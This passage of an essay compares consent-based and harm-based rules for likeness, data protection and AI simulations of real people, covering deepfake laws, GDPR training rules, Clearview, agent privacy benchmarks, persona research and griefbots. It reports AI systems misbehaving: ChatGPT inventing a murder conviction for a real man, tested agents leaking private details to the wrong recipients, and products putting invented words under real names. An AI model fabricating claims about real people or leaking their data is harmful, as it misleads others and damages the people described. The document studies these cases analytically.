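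Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, expanded the state's protection of names and likenesses to cover voices, including simulated ones. It also lets people sue those who distribute software whose main purpose is making unauthorised replicas. The act exempts news, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody where the US Constitution protects them.

The proposed NO FAKES Act, in the version senators introduced in May 2026, would give everyone a national right to decide who may make highly realistic computer-generated copies of their voice or appearance. Heirs could hold the right for up to 70 years after death. Damages would range from $5,000 per work for individuals to $750,000 per work for online services that failed to comply, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026). Because the sums are fixed, a subject could collect them without proving how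 much the replica had harmed her. The Senate Judiciary Committee put the bill on its agenda for June 18, but even if the committee approved it, the bill would still have to pass the full Senate and the House.

The 2025 version had exceptions for news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody. It barred living people from selling the right but let adults license it for up to ten years. A licence had to be signed and include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. These limits address Rothman's worry about permanent releases better than her objection to long licences.

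French law goes further for photographs. According to Blum-Dumontet, anyone who publishes a picture taken in a private place needs written consent from every identifiable person in it, and even a football match can count as private. For pictures taken in the street, the rule applies only if the picture singles someone out. Consent covers only the stated use, so permission to post a picture in a Facebook group does not extend to an advertising campaign. Under that approach, the shop assistant's 2015 form would not cover a talking replica either.

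Article 226-8 of France's criminal code bans sharing fabricated images or voices of a person without their consent, unless the fabrication is obvious or labelled. Labelling an unauthorised imitation therefore makes it lawful. A separate article on sexual deepfakes has no such exception.

Denmark put people's right to their own likeness in its copyright law. This is unusual because copyright normally belongs to the person who makes a work, not the person who appears in it. Some critics in the EU think using copyright law this way could cause problems under international copyright rules.

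British performers want something similar. In November 2026, about 5,000 members of the actors' union Equity, including Ian McKellen and Olivia Colman, sent the government a letter asking for "personality rights" covering voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness, as The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* reported. They want these rights for everyone, but the letter's stated purpose is to stop "malicious" replicas. If claimants had to prove malice, a studio that copied an actor's voice to save money could truthfully say it had none. Parliament had just removed this problem for sexual images.

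| Law or bill | Consent | What else the prosecutor or claimant needs | Nearest design |
|---|---|---|---|
| England: old sharing offence | must be missing | intent to cause distress | Both-grounds prohibition, with intent in place of harm |
| England: basic sharing offence, and making or requesting a deepfake | must be missing | no reasonable belief in consent | Consent rule for listed images |
| TAKE IT DOWN: publishing a deepfake of an adult | must be missing | intended or actual harm | Both-grounds prohibition |
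| TAKE IT DOWN: removal | the subject states that it is missing | nothing about harm | Consent rule for listed images |
| Right of publicity | must be missing | an advantage and an injury | Both-grounds prohibition |
| NO FAKES Act | must be missing | nothing about harm | Consent rule with exceptions |
| France: fabricated images and voices | must be missing | no label, and not obviously fake | None of them |
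| Denmark: realistic imitations | must be missing | serious harm, if the imitation is satire | Tiered rule |

None of these laws would clearly protect the colleague from the private rehearsal, because her persona is only text. Equity's term "mannerisms" might come closest, if a court read it broadly enough to include the way she writes emails.

### Free speech

American legislators have less freedom than British ones to drop harm as an element of an offence. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, partly because it punished lies whether or not they hurt anyone. A deepfake is also a kind of false statement, and a law against deepfakes is more likely to survive a constitutional challenge if prosecutors have to prove harm. This may be a good reason for the sixth element of the TAKE IT DOWN offence, even if the requirement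 makes some guilty people harder to convict.

Critics object more to the removal duty. A platform that removes a picture in good faith is immune from liability even if the picture turns out to be lawful, while one that keeps it risks a penalty. The Act gives the person who posted the picture no right to reply. Goodyear reports that many observers think the law is probably unconstitutional because it is too broad and lacks exceptions for free speech.

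For sexual deepfakes, the objection is not very strong. People can criticise Kamala Harris without making sexual images of her, and the narrow definition of an intimate image excludes most political speech. Genuine pictures are harder. For example, a politician who lied about an affair could ask for the removal of a photograph that proves it. The Law Commission allowed for such cases with a public-interest defence, since an intimate image might be the only way to prove a story of national importance. The American removal duty would be better with a similar exception, even if platforms sometimes took longer than 48 hours to apply it.

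Laws on non-sexual replicas affect far more speech than laws on sexual images do, including satire. Goodyear prefers the right of publicity here because courts already balance it against free speech, and because copyright-style removal systems let the person who posted something contest a complaint. That is an improvement, but a satirical video about a candidate loses much of its value if the platform restores it only after the election. Exceptions for parody also offer weak protection, because a filter can match a face to a list of people who have objected but cannot reliably recognise parody. A platform facing liability of $750,000 per work will not want to risk keeping a video that might not qualify.

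Denmark's exception for satire at least gives courts a test, which is whether the imitation is misinformation that can do serious harm. A minister could not remove a cartoonish video of herself singing about her tax policy, but she could act against a realistic video, presented as satire, in which she falsely announces that the polling stations have closed.

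## Data protection and privacy law

Many people think that European law forbids companies from using anyone's data without consent. Cookie banners encourage this belief, but the duty to ask about cookies comes mainly from a separate law, the ePrivacy Directive. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers most uses of information about identifiable living people. An organisation needs a legal ground for each use, and consent is only one of six:

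1. the person has consented;
2. the organisation needs the data for a contract with her, as a shop needs an address to deliver a sofa;
3. another law requires the organisation to use the data, for example to report wages to the tax office;
4. someone's life depends on it;
5. a public body needs the data for its official work; or
6. the organisation or somebody else has a legitimate interest in using the data, and her interests do not override it.

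The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, states in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that no legal ground for processing personal data ranks above the others.

The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, politics or sex life. To use it, an organisation also needs the person's explicit consent or a specific exception, such as that she has plainly made the information public. The GDPR as a whole is therefore closest to a tiered rule.

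In *Russmedia* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice applied the stricter rules to a Romanian website where someone had posted a fake advertisement offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The court held that the site must identify such advertisements before publishing them, and check that the advertiser is the person shown or has her explicit consent. An unsupported statement that she had agreed would probably not be enough.

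### Training a model on public posts

Suppose a developer collects millions of public posts to train a language model, including the former colleague's. The developer cannot realistically ask everyone for consent, so it relies on legitimate interests. The EDPB's opinion, which the Irish regulator requested, divides the test for legitimate interests into three steps.

The developer must first name a purpose that is lawful, precisely described and real. Building a chatbot to help users qualifies, but collecting posts in case they prove useful does not.

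Using personal data must also be necessary for that purpose. If a less intrusive method would work just as well, the developer must use it. Training a model requires ordinary prose, but it rarely requires knowing who wrote a post about an office move, so the developer may have to remove names or collect less data.

This step sometimes makes consent relevant again. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors, the Court of Justice pointed out that the association could have asked the members first. A developer that wants to train a model on its own customers' chats could also ask them, but one that collects strangers' posts usually can't.

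Finally, the developer has to weigh its interest against those of the people in the data. The EDPB lists many factors, including how private the information is, how many people it concerns, and what could happen to them later. People's reasonable expectations also matter. The colleague may know that her posts are public, but someone else may not know that a cousin has posted about her illness. Mentioning AI training in a privacy policy does not by itself mean that people expect it.

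A developer can tip the balance in its favor with safeguards such as replacing names with invented ones, skipping websites that object to scraping, or filtering personal details out of the model's answers.

This test gives the colleague no veto, but it differs slightly from the harm rule. The EDPB counts people's interest in keeping control of their data, so her loss of control has some weight even if nothing else happens to her. The developer also has to carry out and document the assessment, whereas Mill would put the burden on whoever wanted to restrict the developer.

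She can also object under Article 21 of the GDPR. She has to give reasons connected with her own situation, and the developer must then stop using her data unless it has compelling grounds that override her interests. This is an opt-out rule with a balancing test, except for direct marketing, where the developer must stop whatever her reasons are. But an objection can come too late, because removing her posts from a dataset is much easier than removing their influence from a finished model. The EDPB therefore suggests that developers wait a while between collecting the data and training on it, and offer an unconditional opt-out from the start.

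A court in Cologne applied the test to Meta in May 2025, when a consumer association sought an urgent order to stop the company from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused the order because it accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative. It also gave weight to safeguards such as the opt-out. The decision was provisional and made under time pressure, but it shows that a company can pass the test without asking for consent.

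If a developer fails the test, regulators can fine it or order it to erase the data, and in some cases the model. But if the finished model is anonymous, meaning the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant, the EDPB thinks the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use. Someone who holds the consent rule might find this too generous, since the people whose posts were used to train the model never agreed to it.

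### The proposed AI clause

The EU may soon add a clause on AI training to the GDPR. The European Commission's proposal would let developers rely on legitimate interests when they build and run AI systems. Member states explicitly opposed the clause in their draft of April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but on October 21 they agreed on a version of it, now called Article 88bis. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the wider package, as Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The clause is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027.

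KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that many developers already rely on legitimate interests, and that the clause would mostly confirm a practice that lawyers had disputed. The balancing step and the right to object would remain. The training set would be allowed to contain sensitive data only incidentally. A company that found some would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers.

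In *AI*, from the Vienna privacy group noyb, the campaigner Max Schrems calls the clause "a digital expropriation of Europeans". The group thinks it would let companies assume that their interests override everyone else's, even for decades-old chats and people who have never used their products.

KIberblick's reading seems closer to the clause's wording, because the legal ground the clause relies on includes a balancing test. But noyb's worry is reasonable. If regulators treat AI training as legitimate by default, the right to object will be the main protection left, and people can't exercise that right if they don't know a company has their data.

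### Private users

The GDPR does not apply to people who use personal data for "purely personal or household" activities, so someone who rehearses a family argument with an AI playing his brother does not need a legal basis for using his brother's data.

The exemption is narrow. In 2003 the Court of Justice refused it to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had written about other volunteers on her website, because anyone on the internet could read the page. A user who posts the transcript of a rehearsal publicly would lose the exemption for the same reason. A manager who rehearses a dismissal probably never had it, because the rehearsal is part of the job. The employer would then need a legal ground for using the employee's data and would normally have to tell her about it. She would learn about the persona but still could not forbid it outright.

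The exemption also does not cover the company that provides the tool. Even when the user in the running example is exempt, that company may have to justify what it does with the colleague's posts.

### A false murder conviction

In March 2025 noyb (2025) filed a complaint with Norway's data protection regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen with no criminal record. Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story included his real home town and the correct number of sons, which made it more believable.

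The complaint relies on the GDPR's accuracy principle, which obliges organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase false personal data. The principle depends on neither consent nor harm. Holmen's agreement to the processing would not make the answer accurate, and noyb does not have to show that anyone believed it. This helps Holmen because he asked the question himself, and his conversation does not prove that anyone else saw the answer. He feared that others might see it, and BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* quotes him as saying, "Some think that there is no smoke without fire."

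OpenAI warns users that its models can be wrong about people. noyb treats this as an admission that the company cannot comply with the accuracy principle. The law requires reasonable steps to ensure accuracy. noyb would be right about all current language models if the law instead required every generated sentence about a real person to be true. How much a developer can reasonably do is still unclear. Newer versions of ChatGPT can search the web, and noyb accepts that this may make the same mistake less likely.

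The group wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and suggests a fine. An adjustment might remove this story but leave the model able to generate another false one. OpenAI could instead block Holmen's name, but that would also block true statements about him and about anyone with the same name.

Harm does matter when people want compensation. In 2023 the Court of Justice considered a claim by a man who was upset that Austria's postal service had linked him to a particular party when it predicted people's political sympathies without their consent. The court held that a breach of the GDPR is not enough on its own to win damages. He also had to show that he had suffered harm, though it did not have to be serious.

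### Illinois and the federal courts

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is much closer to a pure consent rule. It requires a private company to get a person's written permission before collecting her fingerprint, her voiceprint or a scan of her face.

In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued an amusement park that had scanned her 14-year-old son's thumb for a season pass without getting the written permission that state law required. The park argued that he had suffered no actual injury, but the Illinois Supreme Court held that losing the legal right to control his biometric information was enough to let him sue.

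Damages can then far exceed any harm. The law sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, unless the actual damage is greater. In 2023 the same court held that each scan is a separate violation. The restaurant chain White Castle, whose employees scanned their fingers to see their payslips, estimated that it could owe $17 billion to 9,500 people. The next year the legislature changed the law so that each person could recover only once. At $5,000 each, White Castle's total would be $47.5 million. The change makes the consent rule more workable without requiring proof of harm.

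Federal courts require more than a violation of the law before a person can sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. For 1,853 of them, it had sent reports with this warning to other businesses. The Supreme Court let those 1,853 sue over the agency's careless methods but turned away the other 6,332, whose false records had stayed in the agency's files. The majority compared these records to an insulting letter that someone writes and leaves in a desk drawer. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that Congress had given each person a right to careful treatment and the agency had violated it.

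Holmen's case would look weak by the majority's standard if nobody else ever saw the false answer. But a chatbot's answer is not much like something kept in a desk drawer, because any stranger could ask the chatbot the same question.

The Federal Trade Commission also needs evidence of harm when it accuses a company of unfair conduct. It has to show that:

1. the conduct causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
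2. consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury; and
3. benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

In 2023 the Commission used this test against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of one false match. The Commission relied on the harm to people like her, and did not have to argue that every scan without permission was unfair.

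### One database under four laws

Clearview AI has copied billions of photographs from the internet and turned the faces in them into a searchable database, mainly for the police. An officer can upload a picture of a stranger and find other pictures of that person, with links to the pages they came from. Almost none of the people in the database agreed to be there, and most have probably suffered no loss they could prove.

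| Law | What matters | How it applies to Clearview |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois biometric law | Written permission | The company needed permission for each face scan, whether or not the scan hurt anyone. |
| Access to federal courts | A concrete injury | People can sue only over consequences that the court accepts as an injury. |
| FTC unfairness test | Substantial injury, weighed against benefits | A false arrest counts heavily, but so do crimes solved. |
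| GDPR | A legal ground for the database | Regulators found neither consent nor an overriding legitimate interest. |

Both American approaches applied in *Thornley v. Clearview AI* (2021). The plaintiffs complained that Clearview had profited from their face scans, but deliberately claimed no injury beyond the breach of Illinois law. A federal appeals court agreed that it could not hear a claim without such an injury, so the case went back to the Illinois courts, which did not require one.

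Federal courts are sometimes less strict. The year before, the same appeals court had accepted that collecting fingerprints without informed consent was a concrete injury in itself, a position close to the consent rule.

In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States. A later settlement gave people in a class action a 23% stake in the company's value, so they will receive more if Clearview does well.

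European regulators have fined Clearview repeatedly. In 2022 France's regulator rejected the company's claim to a legitimate interest, partly because people who post a photograph do not expect it to end up in a police search tool. Clearview has no office in the EU and denies that the GDPR applies to it, so the fines are hard to collect.

The harm rule gives a less certain answer. In 2022 police in Georgia jailed Randal Reid for six days over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. A Louisiana sheriff's office had reportedly used Clearview to identify him. Investigators have also used the tool to identify abused children. Someone applying the harm rule might allow the database but forbid arrests based only on a match. Under the consent rule, Clearview would have to delete nearly everyone's data, including that of people police will never search for and children they might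 have rescued.

### Judging data by its use

In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), Solove rejects a different feature of European law, its special treatment of sensitive data. He argues that the categories no longer work because companies can infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones, such as a pregnancy from shopping or a religion from regular trips to one address. In 2022 the Court of Justice accepted that even a spouse's name could be sensitive, since it might reveal someone's sexual orientation. If the law counts every such inference, nearly all data becomes sensitive and the category excludes very little.

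The categories also miss data that is dangerous only when certain people have it. It is safe for a pizza shop to have someone's home address, but not for a violent ex-partner to have it. Solove would therefore regulate data according to how people use it and the harm or risk that follows. OpenAI's rule against revealing private details has a similar problem, because the same detail can be safe to reveal in one conversation and dangerous in another.

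The main objection is that harm is hard to predict. A company can tell whether a database contains medical records much more easily than it can predict who will misuse a list of addresses in five years. It also has a strong incentive to underestimate the risks it creates. Rules based on categories of data are crude, but a regulator can check whether a company has followed them.

Solove's point about inference is still convincing, and a law could answer the objection by treating some categories of data as warnings. For example, medical data might always trigger a careful assessment, though other things could trigger one too. This would not satisfy someone who thinks Clearview wronged people simply by scanning their faces, because Solove's approach makes harm and risk decisive.

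### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers an alternative to both rules. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argues that privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that fits the setting it came from. Medical norms allow a patient to tell her doctor about a lump, and the doctor to tell a surgeon. If the doctor gives the same information to the patient's employer, the doctor breaks those norms.

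*Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a flow of personal information by five things: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the information moves. Consent is one possible term. Others include a duty of confidence, a legal obligation, and an exchange in which both sides share something.

| What happens | Consent rule | Harm rule, counting any loss | Contextual integrity |
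|---|---|---|---|
| A reporter reveals that a minister took a bribe | forbids | forbids | allows |
| A user pastes the colleague's confidential messages about her cancer into a persona tool, and no harm follows | forbids | allows | probably forbids |
| A job applicant agrees to show an employer her therapist's notes, and no harm follows | allows | allows | probably forbids |

Nissenbaum's approach explains the minister's case without a special exception, because exposing corruption is one purpose of journalism. It also explains why the employer's request is odd, even if the applicant freely agreed to it.

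One difficulty is that norms can be bad. In some workplaces everyone gossips about who is pregnant, but that doesn't make it right. Nissenbaum answers that a norm has to serve the values and purposes of its setting, and that a new practice can replace it by serving them better. But people who disagree about those values will disagree about which norms are good, and may well start arguing about harm and consent again.

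The approach works well for an assistant that moves facts between an inbox and a calendar. It is less useful for the colleague's persona if the user builds it only from public posts, because the persona mostly generates new sentences and reveals nothing about her. There are also hardly any settled norms for private imitation.

### Do AI agents follow the norms?

Several groups of researchers, including Goel and Gurevych in *Capable but Careless* (2026), have turned contextual integrity into tests for AI agents.

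*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks with invented people and working versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. In one example, someone in human resources asks an agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent finds a background check among the documents and includes details from it that the manager should not see.

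To decide what an agent should withhold, Guo and colleagues started from a fixed list of 39 kinds of private information. They had a language model judge each detail from three points of view, ranging from very protective of privacy to relaxed, and kept the detail only if all three agreed. They also checked it against laws such as the GDPR. The agents did not see these rules. Another model then checked whether any protected detail had reached someone who shouldn't have it.

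The best agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, leaked something in 32.5% of tasks. The worst, Gemini 3.8 Flash running in Google's agent software, leaked something in 94.4%. All 12 agents completed more than 93% of the tasks, so refusals do not explain the lower leak rates. The software around the model also mattered, since Opus 5 leaked something in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw instead of Claude Code.

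The researchers wrote the instructions to encourage oversharing and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked, so these figures do not measure how often agents leak in everyday use. They are more useful for comparing agents.

The leaks were concentrated in particular tasks. Over five runs, Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in 46% of tasks. If leaks had been independent and equally likely in every task, that figure would have been about 86%.

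The kinds of information that agents leaked support Solove's criticism of sensitive categories. On average, agents leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of American social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They seem better at recognising information that looks secret than at working out who should have it. A hotel booking looks harmless, but a stalker could use it to find out where someone will be on a particular night.

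*IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle one person's information when it exposes someone else, a problem that also arises with twins and message archives. It gave eight older open models 97 short stories about data such as group photographs, shared calendars and contact lists. Six models recognised more than 90% of the time that the data belonged to several people. Seven scored below 74% at identifying the other people it exposed, and five scored below 77% at judging whether sharing was appropriate.

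The last result needs care because sharing was inappropriate in every story. A model that always answered no would have scored 100%, even though it would stop people from sending a group photograph to the friends in it. A better test would pair each story with one in which the same information goes to someone who should have it.

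## Simulating a particular person

Privacy rules mostly concern facts about a person and who receives them. A simulation also produces answers that the person never gave, and someone may act on those answers.

The simplest way to build a persona of a real person is to describe her to a language model and ask it to reply as she would. The description can be a few lines of biography or the transcript of a long interview. If she has written a lot, software can use retrieval, which means searching her writing for passages relevant to each question and adding them to the prompt. For a question about a missed deadline, it would add what she wrote about deadlines. A developer can also fine-tune the model by training it further on her writing, which changes the model itself. If she later withdraws her consent, deleting a transcript disables a persona that depends on it but does not change a fine-tuned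 model.

Fine-tuning can produce a convincing imitation. In 2023 the philosophers Anna Strasser, Matthew Crosby and Eric Schwitzgebel described a version of GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on Daniel Dennett's work, with his permission. They asked experts on Dennett to pick his real answer to a question from a list that included four answers by the model. The experts were right 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

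Sounding like someone is easier than predicting what they would say. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone complained online about a meeting that could have been an email. A real user replied, "Story of my life." The fine-tuned model imitating this user wrote, "You should be grateful you have a job."

According to *ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), training models to be helpful assistants makes them overly agreeable and too much alike when they simulate people. The former colleague's persona may therefore accept an apology that the colleague herself would reject.

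### Volunteers

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 American adults who had agreed to take part. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their life and views. They then answered surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers gave each interview transcript to a language model and had it answer the same questions as that person would.

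The second round was necessary because people answer inconsistently. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, participants repeated their earlier answers 81.25% of the time. The simulations matched those earlier answers 68.85% of the time, so they got about three in ten wrong. Dividing the simulations' figure by the participants' gives the study's best-known result, that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 71% on the same scale, so the two-hour interview added 14 points.

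In November 2026 the team published a revised analysis with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, after removing 27 questions that overlapped with the interview. The model was 69.4% accurate with the interviews and 72.8% accurate when it also had the person's answers to other survey questions. People matched their own answers 79.5% of the time.

The revision also shows how a thin description turns into a stereotype. Simulations based on demographic facts agreed with the real person 61% of the time, but with a generic simulation that had no information about anyone 75% of the time. Those based on interviews and surveys agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%). In the money games, which included deciding how much to share with a stranger, no prompted simulation predicted people's choices better than assuming everyone would make the average choice.

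A simulation can reveal things its subject never said. The interviews directly answered only about one in ten survey questions, but gave the model some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Saying less would not have protected participants much, since accuracy fell only to 67.1% when the researchers deleted 80% of each transcript.

Park and colleagues spent more than six months working on consent with their university's ethics board. They told participants that the models would simulate how they might behave, that complete anonymity was hard to achieve, and that future models might infer more from the same data. Participants can withdraw at any time, even now that the study is over, and for 25 years the team will honour requests to remove data "to the best of our ability". Park told Stanford HAI that people should be able to remove their agent "from all contexts where it is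 functioning". Removing people's data will be harder with the models that the team has since fine-tuned on participants' answers.

Participants consented only to academic research. Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, which sells simulations of human behaviour, and the consent terms prevent the company from using the interviews. Under a pure harm rule, participants who objected to commercial use would have to show how it hurt them.

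### X users whom nobody asked

Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, modelled people who had not volunteered. They collected posts by American and German politicians from the first half of 2023 and ordinary users' replies, including 17.8 million in English. They kept only the most active users and fine-tuned a small model to write posts and replies like theirs. Another model predicted whether a user would reply to a given post. It was correct about 98% of the time on the English test and 70% on the German one, though the researchers had to assume that users who did not reply had chosen not to.

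Schwager and colleagues used models to predict a user's next comment on X or a Luxembourg news site from up to 29 of that user's earlier comments. Earlier comments generally worked better than a written biography. Before fine-tuning, a model given only the biography wrote replies almost five times too long. The biographies are also a privacy problem. Another model wrote them by inferring details such as a user's age, job, beliefs and opponents, so someone who meant only to argue about the news could end up with a political profile.

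Both teams acknowledge that these users did not give explicit informed consent to being imitated. Münker and colleagues argue that they had no alternative, because although inventing users would have solved the privacy problem, they could not have checked whether an invented user's simulated replies were realistic. This is a good argument for studying real people, but it does not explain why the researchers could not ask them. Park and colleagues also compared simulations with real people, all of whom had agreed. Volunteers may be unusual, but so are the most active political commenters on X. Schwager and colleagues needed 4,450 users per language, and writing to that many people is tedious but possible. Most would probably have ignored the message, and silence would not have counted as consent. Ethics boards can sometimes waive consent in such cases, but that does not mean the users agreed.

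The first team decided to publish only aggregate statistics, not its data or fitted models, although this makes the results harder to replicate. But elsewhere in the paper, the team promises to release the raw and processed datasets after acceptance. The second team shares its models and data only on request and for scientific use. It warns that a fine-tuned system performs well with only five to ten of a person's comments, so an impostor would need little more than a public profile. Both teams published their code, so withholding the models protects the users they studied better than it protects anyone else.

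These safeguards matter a great deal under the harm rule, because withholding a model makes impersonation less likely, and neither team reports that anyone was hurt. They make no difference under the consent rule, because posting in public doesn't by itself mean agreeing to be imitated.

*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) defines a "cognitive digital twin" as a computer model of how a particular person thinks, which others use to predict or simulate her or to act for her. A "shadow twin" is one built without her knowledge or meaningful consent. The models of X users are close to shadow twins, though they were made to imitate comments and the researchers did not use them to influence anyone. An employer could build a shadow twin to find out which argument would put a worker off joining a union, and a more accurate twin would then do more harm.

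### Products that use real names

In October 2024, Drew Crecente learned from an online alert that his daughter's name had appeared on Character.AI, a service where people make and share chatbots. An ex-boyfriend had murdered Jennifer Ann Crecente in Texas in 2006, when she was 18. Someone had used her name and yearbook photograph for a persona and described it as a video game journalist, perhaps confusing her with her uncle Brian, who was one. Wired reported that users had started at least 69 chats with it. Character.AI removed the persona after her uncle complained publicly, and said it had broken the company's rules on impersonation.

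The harm was mainly her father's distress, and the family does not seem to have claimed any financial loss. A strict harm rule can count serious distress, but Character.AI could hardly have predicted it without knowing who she was. Applying the consent rule requires no such prediction, because nobody had her agreement. In practice the company's ban worked like an opt-out rule, because the persona stayed up until a relative found it, and a dead person without a watchful relative would have had no protection.

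Grammarly's "expert review" feature used the names of real people, most of whom were able to object. The journalist Julia Angwin sued its parent company, Superhuman, in a federal court in New York on March 11, 2026, and the company withdrew the feature the same day, according to Gizmodo. According to *Grammarly Lawsuit Alleges Software Uses Names of Journalists, Authors*, she alleges in her complaint that the feature used hundreds of names and drew on the experts' published work to produce advice they never gave.

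Angwin also objected to the quality of the advice, saying that the edits attributed to her "were making the sentences worse" (LegalReader, *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature*, 2026). Such edits could damage her reputation if customers believed they reflected her judgement. The suit puts the damages for everyone affected at more than $5 million without asking for a specific sum, according to a Wired report quoted by FlowingData (2026). But $5 million is also the threshold for many federal class actions, so the figure is little guide to what any one expert lost.

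If the edits had been excellent, the harm rule would have given much less reason to object, but Angwin could still complain that a company was selling her name. Grammarly could have offered the same advice without naming anyone, and would have lost only the appeal of the names. That is a good reason to think it should have asked permission to use them.

In *An open letter to Grammarly and other plagiarists, thieves and slop merchants*, the critic Maureen Ryan (2026) is angry that companies like Grammarly leave it to the people they harm to stop them. This is a weakness of opt-out rules. Like OpenAI's opt-out list, they work better for famous people such as Stephen King, whose name was in Grammarly's tool, than for the lesser-known academics that Times Higher Education mentions.

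### The dead

Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, of the University of Cambridge, examined chatbots that imitate dead people in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024). In one of their hypothetical cases, a woman uploads her late grandmother's messages and voice recordings to an app. Talking to the resulting chatbot comforts her at first. After her free trial of the premium version ends, the chatbot starts recommending a food delivery service in her grandmother's voice.

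In another case, a dying man secretly buys a twenty-year subscription so that a simulation of him can keep talking to his children. One of them finds the conversations exhausting but cannot end them, because the contract was between her father and the company. The consent rule permits the simulation because the father agreed to it. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would require consent from both the person a bot imitates and the people meant to talk to it. They also want companies to limit these services to adults and provide a dignified way to retire a bot.

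Requiring the dead person's agreement rules out most simulations of people who have already died, since hardly anyone asked them while they were alive. That seems right for the app that sells advertising, but harsh if the granddaughter only wants to ask a private model how her grandmother might have comforted her. Other evidence can suggest whether the person would have agreed. A woman who spent her last years recording stories for her grandchildren probably would not have minded, while one who burned her letters probably would have. This is only hypothetical consent, but nobody can ask either woman now.

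### Patients who cannot answer

When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, doctors usually ask relatives what she would have wanted. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives predicted patients' treatment choices correctly only about 68% of the time. Many relatives find the responsibility agonising.

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Brian Earp and colleagues propose fine-tuning a language model on material specific to a patient, such as her writings and earlier treatment decisions, and using its predictions as evidence of what she would choose. An older proposal relied on the preferences of people with similar demographic characteristics. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction of that kind would fail to respect the patient, because it ignored her own values and reasons. Earp and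 colleagues think a model of the individual would largely avoid this objection.

People could agree to such a model in advance, when they write down their other wishes about medical care. The difficult case is a patient who never considered it. Applied strictly, the consent rule forbids the model and leaves the decision to someone like her daughter, who also has to imagine her mother's answer without permission. The harm rule would allow the model if it improved on the daughter's guesses and kept the patient's emails secure.

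It is uncertain whether such a model would predict a patient's wishes better than relatives do. Park and colleagues predicted survey answers much better than choices about money, and a choice about a ventilator has far higher stakes. Researchers could ask healthy volunteers what treatment they would want, then compare how well the model and the volunteers' relatives guess their answers. But people sometimes change their minds once they are ill, so even a good result would leave some doubt. For now, the model would be safer as one more piece of evidence for the family than as the decision-maker.

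### Five conditions for a duplicate

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm set out a "minimally viable permissibility principle" in *The ethics of personalised digital duplicates* (2024). It lists conditions that they think people with different moral views could accept for making and using a duplicate of a real person:

1. the person gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use;
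2. it has at least some positive value;
3. it is transparent to the people who interact with it;
4. its makers take appropriate steps to reduce harm and risk; and
5. there is no reason to think that the situation requires the real person.

The first and fourth conditions make the principle resemble a rule under which either ground is enough to prohibit an act, and the other three add requirements. The table applies all five to the cases above.

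| | Consent | Some value | Transparency | Risks reduced | Real person not required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,052 volunteers | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, for research |
| The X users | no | yes | yes, for the researchers | partly | yes, for research |
| Jennifer Crecente's persona | no | very little | partly, since its description was false | no | doubtful |
| Grammarly's experts | no | some | disputed | no | doubtful, since the names were the attraction |
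| The grandmother who advertises | no | some comfort | not about the advertising | no | doubtful |
| The patient predictor | only if she agreed earlier | yes, if accurate | yes, if doctors explain it | needs testing | yes, if she cannot answer |
| The colleague's persona | no | yes | yes | mostly, if it stays private | yes, if the real conversation follows |

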